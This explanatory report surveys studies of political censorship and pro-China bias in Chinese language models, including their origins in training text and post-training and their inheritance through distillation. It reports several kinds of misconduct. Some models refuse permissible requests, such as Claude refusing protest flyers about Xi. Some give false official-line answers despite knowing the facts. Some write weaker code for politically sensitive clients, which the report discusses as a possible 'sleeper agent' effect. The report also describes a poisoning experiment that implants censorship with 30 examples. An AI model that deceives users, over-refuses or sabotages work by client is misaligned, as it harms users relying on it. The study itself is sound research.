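Alibaba's Qwen models are the natural place to look for change over time, because many other models are built on them. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the website of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025 started from Qwen. Frank put the 16 Chinese prompts to four Qwen models from three generations.

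| Model | Release | Refusals | Average score of the other answers (5 = pure official line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on the matched prompts about other countries, so they were not simply deferring to governments in general.

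The rise from one refusal to four could easily be due to chance, but the fall from four in 16 to none in 32 probably isn't. However, two of the larger Qwen3.5 model's replies were short stock texts that Gemini also labelled as close to refusals. Frank did not check the perfect scores of 5.00 against human judgement.

The official-line score was already 4.33 in September 2024, so official-line answers were the usual response from the start. By 2026 the model also gave them to questions it used to decline. R1's censored answers had likewise been mostly official-line answers rather than refusals. A test that counts only refusals would classify Qwen3.5 as uncensored.

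China's rules may have encouraged the change. The 2024 requirements set a minimum refusal rate for some questions, but the November 2025 standard kept that minimum only for reference. Qwen3.5 appeared three months later. No evidence links the new standard to the change, and Alibaba may have wanted a model that annoys fewer users.

Reports on newer Qwen models also describe answers that follow the official line. Interpretic AI, a company that publishes altered versions of Qwen, put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. According to the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an AI grader judged 98 of the 113 answers to sensitive questions (87%) to be censored. That is far higher than any refusal rate in Pan and Xu's paper, but the grader assessed censorship in general, not only refusals. Interpretic has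 not named the grader, and it benefits from a high figure because it distributes a de-censored version.

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, published on 2 October 2026, reported that Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. According to its summary, Qwen has "no memory" of Tiananmen Square and no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear that Chinese internet users have compared with Xi Jinping. "No memory" may be the wrong description, because a model can hold facts that it doesn't state, as R1 did.

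Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that the China Media Project, a research group, got Qwen3 to explain how it answers questions about China's international reputation. The model's reply mentioned "specific guidelines" for making the answer positive. This is suggestive evidence that such guidelines exist, but models often produce made-up explanations of their own behaviour, so it does not establish what Alibaba told or trained the model to do.

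### DeepSeek has gone the other way

The German company Aleph Alpha published a larger test on 28 September 2026, with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China. *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), on the Czech website Jarvis AI, reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 70% of the time and Mistral Small 92%. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid dependence on foreign suppliers, so it has a commercial reason to stress these differences. Still, its grading was strict with American models too, since 30% of Claude's answers did not count as balanced.

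DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. If Aleph Alpha used DeepSeek's own service, its filters may have caused some of those refusals. But another test in October found that DeepSeek's latest model refuses often, while other recent Chinese models rarely do.

The two best-known Chinese developers have moved in opposite directions on refusals. Qwen models went from refusing some questions to refusing almost none. DeepSeek's R1 nearly always gave the official line when it censored a question, but a later DeepSeek model often refuses to answer. The tests used different questions, so the exact size of the change is unknown.

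The official line can also appear in answers to questions that don't mention China. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description. It then defended China's management of the internet, partly on the grounds that it promotes social stability.

### The ranking in October 2026

The October test came from the evaluation company Vals AI. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to models from several countries, in five languages, and scored each answer from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

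R1, by then 21 months old, scored as the most pro-China model, followed by Qwen3.8 Max, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Solar Pro 4, from South Korea, came next and scored as more pro-China than the remaining Chinese models. An earlier Solar model had also shown a gap of 10 to 20 points in Frank's screen, so Solar Pro 4's high score is probably not an accident of one set of questions. MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon and two other American models. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, scored as the least pro-China.

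The ranking measures more than censorship. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government favourably by Western liberal standards, or argues for strong government authority. A model can do the last two without hiding any facts. A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model's answers, but it doesn't by itself show that the developer trained the model to censor.

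DeepSeek's place on the chart also depends on whether readers choose to count a refusal as neutral, count it as fully pro-China or leave it out. This choice matters a great deal for DeepSeek's latest model because it refuses so often, but it hardly matters for Qwen.

### The language of the question

Most of the models in the Vals AI test, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov suspects that a model infers the type of reader from the language, and so answers a question in simplified Chinese from a mainland point of view. That alone should shift American models' answers about as much, so the larger differences in Chinese models are probably due in part to their training.

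Censorship also seems to weaken in languages that matter less to a Chinese developer. According to the anoni.net article, a May 2025 test by SpeechMap, a public research project, found that the open-weight Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese. The models also censored it in English, but only sometimes in Finnish. R1 had censored fewer questions in Korean and Farsi than in Chinese.

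In Frank's tests, GLM-Z1 gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 English prompts about China, including the provocative ones on Tiananmen. When prompted in Chinese, it refused to answer on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, even though it had stated the facts in English.

The language of the prompts explains why two studies seem to disagree about the seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship when they prompted it in English, while Frank found that 78% of its answers in Chinese followed the official line. When Frank prompted it in English, the model refused none of the 32 prompts. In Chinese, an automatic count found two refusals in 16 prompts, and the other answers averaged 3.54 on the official-line scale.

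Frank's Chinese prompts were all accusatory or provocative, which may have increased the censorship. But equally harsh English prompts drew no refusals, so language is the most likely reason for the different results. Someone who tested this model only in English could reasonably call it uncensored, then give it to Chinese-speaking users who would get mostly official-line answers. Those answers may not originate in R1, because DeepSeek built the model on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

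European models can also take Beijing's side when prompted in Chinese. Mendès France asked Mistral Medium, a French model, about the camps in Xinjiang. In Chinese, it denied that they existed or answered "no" in 69 of 70 replies. It never did so in French or English, and American models did so in only two of 138 replies. The newer Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, sometimes citing Chinese law. No Chinese regulator requires Mistral to censor its models for French customers, so the behaviour more likely came from training on Chinese text or on text written by Chinese models.

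*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in traditional Chinese and in English. A model passed a question if its answer acknowledged the Republic of China (Taiwan) as sovereign and self-governing and used none of Beijing's stock phrases. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, Qwen 2.5 72B passed three in Chinese and two in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two and one. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, infers that the developers deliberately tuned these models to spread Beijing's position to English speakers.

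Ten questions are too few to support that. Qwen and Kimi each did worse in English by one question. DeepSeek's gap was four questions, but a gap that large would occur by chance at least one time in eight if language made no difference. Ko also reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, which seems to include every model without a perfect score in both languages. Llama 3.3 passed nine questions in each language and Qwen3 Max passed none in either, so neither model's score changed with the language.

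The choice of script may explain part of the result. People in Taiwan write in traditional characters, so text in that script is more likely to describe the island as a country with its own president and national day. Ozerov supports this, having found slightly less favourable answers about China in traditional than in simplified characters, but the difference was too small to explain the whole result. The evidence is stronger that the Chinese models did badly on Taiwan in both languages. Ko gave GPT-5.2 full marks in each, while no Chinese model that Ko reports on in detail passed more than half the questions in either.

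### The setting around the question

In the Vals AI test, Ozerov also added a system prompt saying that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Naming the United States generally made answers less favourable to China, while naming mainland China made some models' answers more favourable. Anyone who runs the weights can write such a prompt, so a user abroad can weaken the official line a little without retraining the model, though a prompt could also strengthen it.

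Results also changed, in some cases substantially, when Ozerov forced models to reply with only yes or no. Under this constraint, the models wrote more often in their reasoning about what answer the tester expected. Quick multiple-choice tests may therefore partly measure how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

Ozerov then ran Chinese models in agent harnesses, programs that let a model work through a task in steps and use tools such as a file editor. Two coding harnesses, Pi and DeepSeek's own, typically reduced both refusals and agreement with official positions. This may be because a harness surrounds the question with technical instructions, making it look less like the short, direct questions that developers probably used to train the censorship.

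## Effects on code and other work that is not a political question

Most of the work coding agents do has no political content, but a model's political training could still affect it. Since November 2025, three companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names a client or place that is sensitive for Beijing. The best-measured effects are modest, and none of the companies has established the cause.

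### DeepSeek-R1 and clients in Tibet

The first report was CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, tested the full R1 from its published weights, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only one sentence in the system prompt. In every version, CrowdStrike told R1 that it generates code. Some versions added a client ("for a financial institution"), a place or group ("based in Tibet", "run by the Falun Gong"), or both. Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China has banned.

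CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the sentence and ran each version five times on every task. A language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the scoring, a staff member rated 85 answers by hand, and the model identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them.

When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

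Each version of the sentence produced only 250 answers, so chance alone could account for a difference almost as large as eight points. CrowdStrike also seems to have picked out the largest of many differences, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Still, it reports statistically significant increases for Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance is no more likely to raise the rate for politically sensitive names than for harmless ones. The article gives no figures for most of the other phrases, so readers can't check how many harmless ones did as badly.

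CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web app for a Uyghur group. R1 produced a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the app never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open that page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, and 35% of them hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws, though CrowdStrike gives no numbers for them.

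R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before refusing, R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, often with pieces of code, but then gave only a one-line apology as its final answer. Sometimes the reasoning included a warning that helping the group "might be against policies", followed by a decision to focus on the technical side. R1 usually skips its reasoning on direct political questions, but a test that looks for missing reasoning would overlook these coding refusals because they include it.

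### Four Chinese models and an American client

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese coding models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt described the client as a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

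The 130% figure probably rests on few runs. According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score. Those 1,016 runs covered five models and 27 descriptions of the client, an average of fewer than eight runs per combination. Booz Allen is also a US government contractor that wants Washington to ban Chinese models from government work and promotes its own tools for testing them.

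Its refusal test has a better control. Booz Allen asked the models to build tools for American agencies, such as a program to detect a Chinese state hacking group, and made matching requests about Russia. It reports that the Chinese models always refused the requests about China and always accepted those about Russia. They can't have refused every time, because no average refusal rate in the report is above 80%. Two of the China requests also had no Russian counterpart. But if the pattern broadly holds, general caution about military or intelligence work does not explain the refusals.

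Like the other Chinese models, Kimi refused politically sensitive coding work, but its code was no worse when written for an American agency. A model can evidently learn to refuse such work without learning to write weaker code for Beijing's opponents.

### The same web service for different clients

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for organisations that use them, ran a more tightly controlled experiment in October 2026. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, which lets users sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo changed only the phrase naming the client each time.

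Hirundo ran every app and attacked it with the exploits included in BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as exploitable if at least one attack worked, so the result did not depend on a language model's rating of the code.

The model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the American contractor's apps and 59% of the Chinese contractor's. Hirundo's headline figure of 19% expresses this gap of 11 percentage points in relative terms, since 70 is about 19% more than 59. With samples of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from under two percentage points to about 20.

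The main flaw was that the app checked whether a user had logged in, but not whether the secret they requested was their own. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* that almost 47% of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group leaked secrets in this way, compared with about 37% of the apps from neutral prompts, which named no client or asked for a football fan club's website.

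Common code scanners are poor at finding this flaw because they look for suspicious code, and the flaw is missing code. Hirundo ran the scanner Semgrep, with a set of rules from Meta, over 1,840 apps. Semgrep flagged two, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144.

Hirundo then altered the model's weights to remove its political alignment and repeated the tests.

| Clients compared | Measure | Original model | Modified model |
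|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Exploitable apps | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral clients | Apps that leak secrets | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| US defence contractor and neutral clients, with an instruction to write secure code | Exploitable apps | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

### How far the 11-point gap can be trusted

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. Even if the client made no difference, one task would have shown the clearest gap by chance. If the 190 apps for each client were new runs, separate from the trial, the 11-point gap may be a fair estimate for this web service, but the gap on a typical task is probably smaller.

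The clients were also deliberately chosen to be extreme. Few developers tell a coding model that they work for a defence contractor or a Hong Kong democracy group, and the experiment shows little about what happens when the client is an American bank or a Taiwanese shop.

BaxBench's ranking counts only apps that pass a full functional test. Hirundo counted every app that ran and let users log in, because the stricter rule would have excluded most of this small model's apps. Many of the exploitable apps therefore also had other faults, which a developer might have noticed before putting the apps online.

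Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half of the apps failed even for the favoured Chinese client, so anyone who uses this model's code needs other safeguards anyway. If those safeguards include real attacks on the running app, they should catch many of the extra flaws too.

Luria takes the results from the modified model as proof that the weakness is in the weights and comes from political alignment. There was already little doubt that the weakness is in the weights, because Hirundo ran them itself with no filters around them, as CrowdStrike had done earlier.

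The second part is less certain. For the two defence contractors, the gap shrank from 11 points to one, but a change that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The test with the security instruction, which used only 70 apps for the American contractor, has the same problem. The change for the Hong Kong group is harder to attribute to chance.

The modified model also did better for neutral clients, with its share of exploitable apps falling from 59% to 48% when the prompt included the security instruction. The modification may therefore have changed how the model writes code in general, as well as its politics. In one other comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly weaker apps for the US contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this gap as an effect of the type of organisation, and no longer of the country.

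Hirundo sells this kind of repair, so it benefits if customers believe that the fault exists and that the repair works. The anoni.net article found no outside replication by 1 November 2026, although Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the original findings.

### Sabotage, side effect or association

Luria compares Qwen3-Coder to a "sleeper agent", the term safety researchers use for a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. None of the three companies has evidence of the deliberate design that this comparison suggests. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent, and Hirundo states in its appendix that its study can't determine whether the behavior was intended.

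China's rules give developers a reason to train political refusals but no reason to weaken anyone's software. A saboteur would also gain little from a model that writes an exploitable app for a Chinese defence contractor 59% of the time. But a careful saboteur might want a small effect that is easy to deny, so the size of the gap doesn't rule out intent.

CrowdStrike suggests a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere too. If R1 learned to treat Falun Gong and the Uyghurs as bad subjects, mentioning them might also make its code worse. A simpler possibility is that training a model to refuse certain tasks makes it perform them worse when it carries them out anyway. Booz Allen gives an example from the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, which cited a rule against military assistance in its reasoning and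 then wrote air-defence code that relied on six software packages that don't exist. But this is a single case, and the rule concerned weapons rather than Chinese politics.

The side-effect explanation also has to account for Kimi, which refused requests but did not write weaker code. The effect may depend on how a developer carries out the political training.

Another possible cause is the text a model first learned from. Articles about Tibetan and Uyghur organisations often describe hacked websites, and small campaign groups may publish amateurish code. A model that learned these associations could write weaker software for such clients without any political training. This would not readily explain why an American defence contractor gets worse code than a Chinese one.

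CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The biases probably came from R1, but CrowdStrike gives no figures that rule out Llama having had them before the distillation. If they did come from R1, it could have learned them from its training text or in post-training.

Some of the variation may be unrelated to politics. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined how small random changes to a prompt affect the security of generated code in models including Qwen3-Coder-30B. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that removing a single phrase can change how often open models write insecure code. If almost any edit has some effect, comparing results for two clients can't show that the client's politics caused the difference.

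Researchers could test dozens of clients on randomly chosen tasks, including organisations of the same kind from China, the United States, Russia and India. Political training would be a plausible cause only if results for Beijing's opponents were worse than normal variation between clients would explain. The researchers could then compare a model before and after post-training. If the gap already existed before post-training, that would suggest it came from the pretraining text.

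A gap that appeared only after post-training could still be accidental or deliberate. The most useful experiment would take a model without the gap and train one copy on political refusals and official-line answers, with no code among the examples. A second copy would get the same amount of training in refusing some harmless subject. If only the first copy then wrote weaker code for Beijing's opponents, a side effect of the political training would be enough to explain the findings. Repeated failures to produce the gap would make sabotage more plausible, though proof would probably require the developer's own training data.

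### Official wording on Taiwan in routine tasks

Political positions can also enter work that involves no code. Ozerov gave models tasks that touched on Chinese politics only in passing, and some models, including OpenAI's most recent image model, inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A user who doesn't review the output could publish this wording.

Ozerov also tested decision models, which produce quick structured outputs for jobs such as sorting documents. Some assigned high probabilities to pro-China positions. A company that uses one in an automated process might never see a sentence that reveals the leaning.

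As with Mistral's answers in Chinese, the image model's wording on Taiwan more likely comes from its training material than from Chinese rules. "Taiwan, Province of China" is the name in the international standard for country codes, and many websites copy it into their forms and menus. A Chinese model that fills in a form with this phrase may be repeating the standard. Political training is the better explanation if Chinese models use the phrase clearly more often than foreign models on the same task.

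## Where the behaviour comes from and how derived models inherit it

A model can pick up a government's position from its pretraining text, without any developer intending it, or from post-training that rewards that position. Text shaped by state media reaches AI companies in every country, but only companies subject to Chinese rules have much reason to post-train a model to satisfy them. When a company elsewhere builds on a Chinese model, the new model can inherit the effects of both kinds of training.

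### Training text that the state has already shaped

The most thorough evidence on training text comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six linked studies in *Nature*. The researchers started with two collections of Chinese news that the state had written or selected. One held 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app Alibaba developed for studying Xi Jinping's thought.

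The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. For some political keywords, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

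China's own developers may have even more lopsided training data. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) point out in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* that the 2024 safety requirements exclude Wikipedia from training data because China blocks the site.

American companies do not publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised any state media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the two news collections. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. Their training text therefore probably included the state's wording.

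To find out what such text does to a model, the team further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with little Chinese in its training data, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. State-controlled news that was not scripted and ordinary Chinese web text also shifted the answers, but less.

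After training on 64,000 scripted news articles, the model answered that China is a democracy when asked whether it is an autocracy. A version trained on the same number of ordinary web documents still called it an autocracy. The effect also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in a commercial model, where such text is a small share of the training data.

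Waight and colleagues also put political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, unlabelled and translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on questions unrelated to China. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 84% for answers from GPT-4o and 88.2% for answers from Claude Opus. The team found the same pattern when they repeated the test on the newest models available when the article came out.

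The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its government in the local language compared with English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. People there may also write more favourably about their government for reasons other than state media. The Chinese experiments make the training-text explanation more plausible, but they don't prove it for Turkmenistan or Vietnam. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been unintentional, but they worry that governments will now try to influence them on purpose.

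This explains a favourable tone better than it explains refusals, which American models also sometimes give on Chinese politics. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten commercial models, including at least one from DeepSeek, to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer countries.

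Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a flyer about Xi, with a warning that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. The Board ran its tests from Australia, where such criticism is neither sensitive nor illegal. A model trained on text about a country's speech laws, and trained to avoid helping with anything illegal, may apply those laws to people who live elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

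A refusal to criticise Xi is therefore weak evidence by itself that anyone trained the model to suit the Chinese government. A refusal to state plain facts is stronger evidence, because American models rarely refused to do this in Pan and Xu's test.

### What post-training adds

R1's habit of skipping its reasoning and producing a stock paragraph is hard to explain by training text. The clearest test compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek developed both from the same pretrained network. Naseh and colleagues asked V3 the 10,030 English questions that R1 had censored. V3 gave the official line on 12.92% and refused 0.48%, or 13.4% in all. Most of the refusals were about Tiananmen.

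If text alone had produced R1's censorship, V3 should have censored about as much, since it was trained on the same text. Most of the difference must come from what DeepSeek did to R1 afterwards. The way the questions were selected can't explain the gap. The researchers chose them because R1 censored them, so any other model was bound to look milder, but R1 also censored at least 88% of a later set that nobody had selected in this way, still far above V3's 13%.

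The comparison provides much less evidence about V3. Its 13.4% could come from the shared text or from its own post-training, and V3 might censor more in Chinese or on questions that R1 happened to answer. V3 also ran on Microsoft's cloud service, so the test left out DeepSeek's filters.

The researchers gave the same questions to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and counted 13 clear refusals in 10,030, also mostly about Tiananmen. This shows that a Chinese company can release a reasoning model that almost never refuses such questions in English. It is weaker evidence about the source of R1's behaviour, because Alibaba used different training text as well as different post-training. QwQ may still have censored its answers, since Qwen models usually do so by repeating the official line, and Naseh and colleagues give no count of such answers for QwQ. The same model was much stricter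 on Alibaba's website than when the researchers ran it locally.

Neither comparison shows what DeepSeek intended. Its staff may have written censored answers for R1 to imitate, or they may have reused answers from an older, censored model without checking each one closely. The rules did give them a training target. In August 2024, according to Ito and Takaguchi, a Chinese electronics standards institute and Fudan University published 2,100 sample test questions for AI services, 700 of them about violations of socialist core values. The questions don't name Mao or Xi or mention Tiananmen. R1 censors all three subjects, so DeepSeek probably used other material as well.

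Developers can also shape the training text on purpose, which blurs the line between the two sources. In an August 2023 white paper on the safety of its models, Baidu listed data cleaning as one of its ways of handling sensitive content, alongside controls on the models' inputs and outputs. Removing an event from the training text is as deliberate as rewarding the model for refusing to discuss it, but an outsider would find the removal much harder to detect.

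Outsiders are mostly guessing about where the behaviour comes from because developers publish the weights but not the training data. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Willison (2025) summarises, sees the closed training data as the root problem in judging Chinese open models. The Chinese-language article *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) notes that the two October 2026 studies of Qwen, by Interpretic and Hirundo, measured only outputs and did not test training data and post-training separately.

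### The facts are usually still in the weights

Getting a censored model to answer properly requires knowing whether it lacks the facts or withholds them. A model that never learned what happened at Tiananmen in 1989 would have to be taught. CBS News used the phrase "no memory" to describe Qwen's response on Tiananmen, which implies that Qwen never learned the facts.

Tests of several Qwen models contradict this. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used GPT-5.2 to write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B each question five times and selected the 100 it answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

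The researchers then made a list of true facts to mark the answers against. They collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an American model that doesn't censor these subjects, and split them into single facts. Another model checked each fact, and the researchers dropped any that appeared in fewer than three of the 20 answers, which left more than 1,500. For a question about the symbols people use to remember the Tiananmen protests, the list included candles, the Goddess of Democracy statue and the picture of "Tank Man".

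Qwen3-32B contradicted at least one of these facts in 37% of its answers and refused only 6% of the time. But its answers varied across ten attempts at each question. Without any special prompting, it stated 69% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them, so it must have retained some information about these subjects.

The researchers drew out more of the facts most successfully by changing the format of the prompt, putting unrelated truthful answers before the question, or giving the model a little extra training in general honesty. The table shows how many of the facts each model stated correctly over ten answers.

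| Model | Developer | Asked normally | With the most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Alibaba | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 26% | 92% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 41% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | OpenAI | 98% | not tested |

None of the methods supplied any information about the censored subjects, so the extra facts must have come from the models themselves. The researchers also found that honesty examples written by the censored models generally worked better than examples from Western ones, which rules out Western models as the source of those facts. Training Qwen on ordinary chat examples, with no particular emphasis on honesty, also made it more truthful, so the censorship is probably not very deeply rooted.

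Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. They showed each model one of its earlier answers and attributed it to another model. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers as deceptive and wrongly flagged 8% of its truthful ones. GPT-4.1 mini, judging the same answers, flagged 90% of the untruthful ones and 6% of the truthful ones.

The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 96% of its untruthful answers but also 29% of its truthful ones. It did far worse when the researchers asked it directly whether its last answer had contained errors, reporting errors in 21% of the untruthful answers and 52% of the truthful ones.

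This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the recovered facts. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, which made the task easier. Official statements also have a recognisable style, and a model might flag them for that style without checking their claims. Measurements of the models' internal activations also partly distinguished truthful answers from untruthful ones, which suggests that the models hold some information about which of their statements are true.

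The results are limited evidence of what censored models have learned in general. GPT-5.2 was instructed to ask about the best-known aspects of each subject, and the list contains only facts that a modest American model had also learned. The selection also favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over ones it always refused. Censored models may really lack knowledge of less famous events, such as the "chained woman" case that Lin tried on Qwen 2.

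When Qwen refuses a question or answers falsely about Tiananmen or another famous subject, that is not evidence that the model lacks the facts. Efforts to remove the censorship can therefore focus on changing how the model uses information it already has.

### Learning from a censored model's answers

A new model can inherit censorship through distillation. DeepSeek provided a test of this when it published six smaller models distilled from R1, four built on Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama. It trained them on about 800,000 examples.

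Hardly any of R1's censorship carried over to the six models in English. When Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30%, or roughly 15 to 30 questions. Most of these answers were unusual in that the model wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, and then refused. Many concerned Tiananmen, so a few censored examples may have been in DeepSeek's training set.

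The Llama-based 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate. Casademunt and colleagues considered it for their own tests but dropped it because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest this may be because DeepSeek distilled R1 into an uncensored model.

These low figures are for English questions. In Chinese, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen version gave Frank answers that followed the official line, a behaviour it may have inherited from its Qwen parent.

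Naseh and colleagues then tested how many censored examples it takes to pass the behaviour on. They added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a published set of 1,000 reasoning training examples. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set and tested it with 200 Taiwan questions left out of the training set.

Thirty examples, about 3% of the training set, made the model censor 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). With ten examples it censored 82%. When the researchers replaced R1's answers in ten examples with the same refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%, probably because one sentence is easier to learn than several paragraphs of official prose.

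As the researchers added training examples about Taiwan, the model also censored more questions in ten other sensitive categories. It more often skipped its reasoning on biology, chemistry and physics questions, although it still answered them. If DeepSeek trained R1 on a limited set of political subjects, R1's censorship could have spread in a similar way, beyond what anyone had planned.

Adding censored examples hardly changed the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who checked only those scores would see nothing wrong. On one set of mathematics problems, the model scored 84.6% without the examples and 81.2% with 30 of them. Its score on a set of difficult science questions rose slightly.

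The experiment also helps explain why DeepSeek's distilled models censor so little in English. If the 800,000 examples had contained censored English answers in similar proportions, the models would probably have learned to imitate them. DeepSeek may have left out political questions or concentrated on mathematics and code, where such questions rarely come up.

The result is less reassuring for other developers, because a company that collects R1's answers to a broad range of user questions could easily pick up 30 censored ones about Taiwan without noticing. But the experiment covered only one subject and one starting model. That model already followed the official line in Chinese, so the examples may have strengthened behaviour that was partly there. Repeating the experiment with a Llama model would show whether 30 examples can also teach censorship to a model that has none.

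### Building on Chinese weights

Inheritance is more direct when a company takes a Chinese model's weights and trains them further. Japan has many such models, because Qwen handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. Ito and Takaguchi counted 19 such models that six companies in Japan had released by the end of July 2025, all based on Qwen or DeepSeek.

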